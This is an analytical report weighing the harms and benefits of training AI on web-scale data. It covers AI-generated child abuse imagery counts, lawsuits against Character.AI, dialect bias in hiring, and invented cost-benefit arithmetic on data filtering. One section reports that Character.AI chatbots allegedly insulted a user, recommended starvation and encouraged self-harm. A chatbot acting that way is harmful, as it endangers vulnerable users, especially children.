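The overall total grew much more slowly, by 14% according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, which leaves about 7,000 items for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to about 4,600. The charity suggests that creators may have switched to video when several open-source video models came out that year. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the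 number of still images then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

These counts show growth only roughly, because they depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. The 8,029 files came from only 491 reports, about 16 files each, so a few large finds could change the total a lot. AI imagery is still a small part of the problem. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery in 2025, about 640 for every report with realistic AI material.

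The abuse images in LAION-5B probably explain little of this, because image generators can combine concepts from legal pictures, and offenders can train open-weight models further on abuse images they already have. Removing known abuse images from web-scale datasets would still have kept some victims' images from being used again, but most of the 8,029 files would probably exist anyway. Even removing every detectable picture of a child might not have prevented many of them. When Creţu and colleagues removed such pictures, it still took at most 12 prompts to produce their harmless stand-in for abuse imagery.

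Ordinary training pictures therefore contributed to the harm by giving models the ability to cause it, while the illegal pictures were a smaller factor. Product design also contributed. In January 2026, after reports that users were sexualising images of women and children, X said it would stop its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of people in revealing clothes. X could have set that limit from the start without changing the training data.

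It can be hard to tell whether AI was involved. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These include images altered with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some offenders also now claim that genuine evidence of abuse was made by AI.

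### Chatbot conversations with children

Character.AI runs an app where people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company in January 2026. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, also names the company's two founders as defendants. It alleges that the app lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters and exposed children to sexually explicit material, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*.

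In October, Coleman filed an unredacted version with examples from 2025. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that one chatbot insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, while another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. It's unclear how those conversations came about, and the filing doesn't give every user's age.

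No court has yet tested these allegations. In 2026, Character.AI and Google also settled several lawsuits brought by families, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself. Those cases therefore won't produce a ruling on what caused the harm.

Kentucky blames both the training data and the product. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* quotes the state's claim that training on "vast, uncurated internet data sets" creates a risk of harmful or adult content, particularly without rigorous moderation. Blaming both seems reasonable. FineWeb contains many pages that promote extreme dieting, and a model trained without them might be less likely to recommend starvation. But a model can form an insult or a sexual remark from ordinary words.

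The training data probably contributed to the Character.AI conversations, but the design of the app looks like the larger cause. Changing the product would probably have prevented more of the alleged harm than changing the data. An effective age check would keep many children away from sexual conversations even if the model stayed the same. Instructions and filters also matter. Those in Anthropic's own app roughly halved how often Claude Fable 5 helped with harmful requests.

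Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could also generate illegal images. Members of the public had reached the sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

### Discriminatory decisions

Training data play a more direct role in discrimination. If a model rates an applicant as less suitable for a job because of their dialect, it most likely learned the association from human text. Hateful pages probably contribute, as the experiment on very small models suggests, but the dialect's scarcity in ordinary text may also contribute. Removing the hateful pages would therefore fix only part of the problem.

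This kind of prejudice probably comes from the training data as a whole, including the harmful part. People still decide whether to let a model judge applicants and whether to test it first. Bloomberg Government's article also lists flawed design and unrepresentative testing teams as possible sources of bias.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments on models, which don't show how many people have lost a job or a loan. The people harmed may never find out. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1 in 200 speakers of a dialect because of how they speak. No applicant could tell this from a single rejection, but if a million speakers of the dialect applied, the tool would wrongly reject 5,000 of them.

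### Measured benefits

Benefits need the same test as harms, because a model can be very useful without its harmful training text contributing to that usefulness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that people already use general-purpose AI to good effect in healthcare, education and scientific research. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. That is good evidence that users find the systems helpful, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit or how much their use harms other people.

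In health, some of the benefit comes from programs trained on medical scans rather than web pages, so it isn't evidence in favour of web-scale datasets. A useful tool can also weaken the skill it supports. Computer Weekly, summarising the safety report, cites evidence that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of getting AI support. A hospital may still be better off while it has the tool, but could do worse than before if the tool becomes unavailable.

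The laboratory trial with novices was designed to measure danger, but it is also a rare randomised test of whether AI helps people learn practical science. It found no clear benefit, though a test of laboratory work gives little evidence of how well AI can teach algebra or a foreign language.

The benefits to research are more concrete, at least in mathematics, where models have contributed to new proofs. In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, the graders' estimates suggested that AI saved the biologists weeks of planning, but someone who wanted to spread a crop disease might use much of the same knowledge.

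The clearest experimental result in child protection is that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. A model can learn this skill from ordinary arguments.

None of these benefits has a measured connection to harmful text. The ability to recognise abuse does, but filtering C4 mostly had a small effect on that ability. A company can't reasonably cite a new theorem to justify keeping scam letters in its training data unless the letters helped the model prove it.

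### Why there is no overall total

Nobody seems to have published a credible total of the harms and benefits of training on web-scale data. The safety report is the most ambitious assessment of risk, with contributions from over 100 experts and evidence published before December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues don't attempt a total. They examine risks from misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and acknowledge the benefits without weighing them against those risks. They make no policy recommendations.

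The 2026 edition also concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition included. Anyone who used it as a complete list of harms would miss discriminatory decisions and leaked personal records.

Bengio and colleagues say that data on AI-generated fraud and sexual imagery are too limited to assess the overall risk. Much of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims may not report what happened because they are embarrassed or afraid. Surveys avoid part of this problem. In one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent, though this figure doesn't measure how badly the images affected them.

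The report calls filtering sexual content out of training data an effective way to make such images harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues got much less encouraging results, but they removed pictures of children rather than sexual content, so their results don't directly conflict with the report's claim. Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images after its training data was filtered, so "effective" can only mean that filtering makes misuse harder without preventing it.

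Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. Counting only well-documented harms would favour waiting, because it would leave out the risks that are hardest to measure.

### How the three comparisons differ

A general-purpose language model compares most favourably with having no model at all. If 700 million people each gained a benefit worth £1 a week, the total would be about £36 billion a year. The £1 is a guess, and the harms have no agreed monetary value. But it would take a great deal of ordinary harm, or a disaster, to outweigh even a small benefit to that many people.

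Even a very useful model can compare badly with one trained on filtered data. If its developer could have removed instructions for making weapons and lost almost nothing useful, the model does more harm than it needed to. But filtering out all writing about sexuality would also remove useful medical and personal advice, so in that case the unfiltered model could easily be better.

The answer can also change when a stronger model is compared with a weaker one. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was about ten times as successful as Claude Opus 4.8 at producing working exploits. This ability can help defenders find and fix flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on who gets access and how quickly companies repair their software, neither of which is a property of the training data.

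The answers are different again for a video generator that anyone can download.

| Compared with | Language model | Open-weight video generator |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Probably a large net benefit | Unclear, because some uses are very harmful and the benefits are mostly unmeasured |
| Same model, filtered data | Worse if filtering could have removed weapons instructions cheaply | Worse if the data included known abuse images, but removing all pictures of children may gain little |
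| Weaker model, same data | Unclear, because attackers and defenders both gain | Probably worse for child safety, because better models make more realistic abuse videos |

A company can be right that its language model greatly benefits the world even if a critic is also right that the company should have filtered the training data. The two are addressing different questions, so they disagree only if one of them claims to have answered both.

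### When a rare disaster decides the answer

Counting rare disasters can reverse the decision about whether to filter training data. In this invented example, filtering removes 0.5 units of benefit a year and prevents 0.2 units of ordinary harm, such as insults and minor fraud. That is a net loss of 0.3 units, so the developer shouldn't filter if only ordinary harm is counted.

Now suppose that filtering also makes a disaster costing 10,000 units slightly less likely. Filtering is worthwhile if

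harm prevented + (fall in yearly chance of disaster × cost of disaster) > benefit lost

With these numbers, filtering is worth doing if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 ÷ 10,000, which is 0.00003, or 0.003 percentage points. This means it has to prevent more than three disasters in every 100,000 years of use.

Nobody could measure a change that small by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3 ÷ n. We would therefore need about 100,000 years without a disaster to be reasonably confident that the yearly chance is below 0.003%.

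Researchers can instead split the chance into parts and estimate each one. For a weapon, someone has to try to make it, the model has to supply a step they are missing, and the rest of the plan has to work. The numbers in the next table are also invented. In every case, filtering lowers the chance that the model supplies the missing step from 50% to 20%.

| | Lower guesses | Higher guesses |
|---|---|---|
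| Yearly chance that a capable group tries | 0.1% | 2% |
| Fall in the chance that the model supplies the missing step | 30 points | 30 points |
| Chance that the rest of the plan works | 1% | 5% |
| Fall in the yearly chance of disaster | 0.0003 points | 0.03 points |
| Net result of filtering, in units a year | −0.27 | +2.7 |

Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on which guesses are used, and both the lower and higher sets look defensible. Filtering prevents a tenth of the harm it needs to under the lower set and ten times as much as it needs to under the higher set.

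Experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* can help with the middle estimate because they measure how much a filter reduces a model's knowledge. They can't show how many groups will attempt an attack or how often the rest of a plan would work, so a better filtering experiment could leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

The calculation also assumes the attacker has no alternative. If another company offers an equally capable unfiltered model, filtering one model may hardly change the chance of disaster. It could even increase the chance if the filtered model is less useful to people who develop vaccines or watch for outbreaks. Filtering does more good when every leading developer does it and trusted researchers keep access to the knowledge that was filtered out.

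One objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything. If the disaster does 10 million units of harm instead of 10,000, filtering breaks even by lowering the chance by three in 100 million, and anyone can make up a number that small. This is a good reason to require a plausible account of how a filter would prevent a disaster, but assuming it has no chance of doing so is also a guess, and one less likely to be right.

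### Can benefits to other people make up for abuse?

Even an accurate total of harms and benefits might not settle whether the harm is acceptable. When an offender uses AI to turn a girl's photograph into abuse imagery, she gains nothing from a stranger's ability to write code faster. A person can reasonably accept a painful operation for the sake of better health, because that person gets both the pain and the benefit. Adding up gains and losses across a population treats the girl and the programmer as though they were one person. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

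The objection is even stronger when the training data includes the abuse images themselves. Training on a picture of a victim uses her for a purpose she never agreed to. On this view, she has a complaint even if the picture has no detectable effect on the model's output.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can agree that the images should be removed, because they add almost nothing useful to a general-purpose model and their use harms the victims. The disagreement is about harm that remains after a developer has taken the obvious precautions.

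On that remaining harm, the consequentialist replies that almost every useful technology hurts some people who don't gain from it. Cars kill pedestrians, and offenders use ordinary cameras to record abuse. A rule that benefits to some can never make up for serious harm to others would forbid both cars and cameras. There can also be victims whether a technology is kept or withdrawn. If a chatbot helped a hundred children to report abuse but an offender used it to groom one child, withdrawing it would protect that child but deprive the hundred of its help.

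The comparison with cars only partly answers the objection. Most people travel by road and face some risk from it, so each could have reason to accept the arrangement in advance. The risk from image generators is shared much less evenly. The Internet Watch Foundation found that girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images it assessed in 2025. A girl who faces more of the risk and gets little of the benefit has less reason to accept such an arrangement.

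One compromise is to add up harms and benefits but give serious harm to victims extra weight. In the invented example, filtering prevents 0.2 units of ordinary harm but loses 0.5 units of benefit. Anyone who gives that harm more than 2.5 times the weight of the lost benefit would choose to filter, even with no disaster to prevent. Another compromise is to require every reasonably cheap precaution before counting benefits to other people in favour of releasing a model. Under that rule, a developer couldn't justify skipping a search for known abuse images by pointing to its product's popularity.

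### Who gains and who bears the harm

The benefits of AI go disproportionately to people who are already well off. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Computer Weekly quotes their warning that AI may shift earnings from workers to shareholders and that high-income countries are likely to benefit sooner.

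Sexual harm from AI falls mainly on women and girls. Bengio and colleagues say that the vast majority of apps for creating fake nude images explicitly target women, and that sexual deepfakes are also used in abuse by partners. People can be victims without having used an AI product or agreed to any company's terms.

The people who profit from a product may also have left the company by the time others seek compensation. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the company had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026, with Kentucky's lawsuit still unresolved. Anyone who wins money from a bankrupt company may have to compete with its other creditors to collect it.

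This uneven distribution gives developers a reason to filter too little. Suppose the developer in the invented example bears the whole 0.5-unit loss from filtering, none of the ordinary harm and only a tenth of the loss from a disaster. Filtering then benefits the developer only if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1,000). That threshold is about 17 times the one for society as a whole, so across a wide range of risk reductions, filtering would benefit the public but cost the company money. Legal liability narrows that range by making the company pay for more of the harm.

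Families bear some of the burden of prevention. Britain's National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation now encourage parents not to post pictures of their children publicly, or to share them only with close friends. Families that follow this advice give up the enjoyment of sharing pictures more widely because strangers might misuse them with an image generator.
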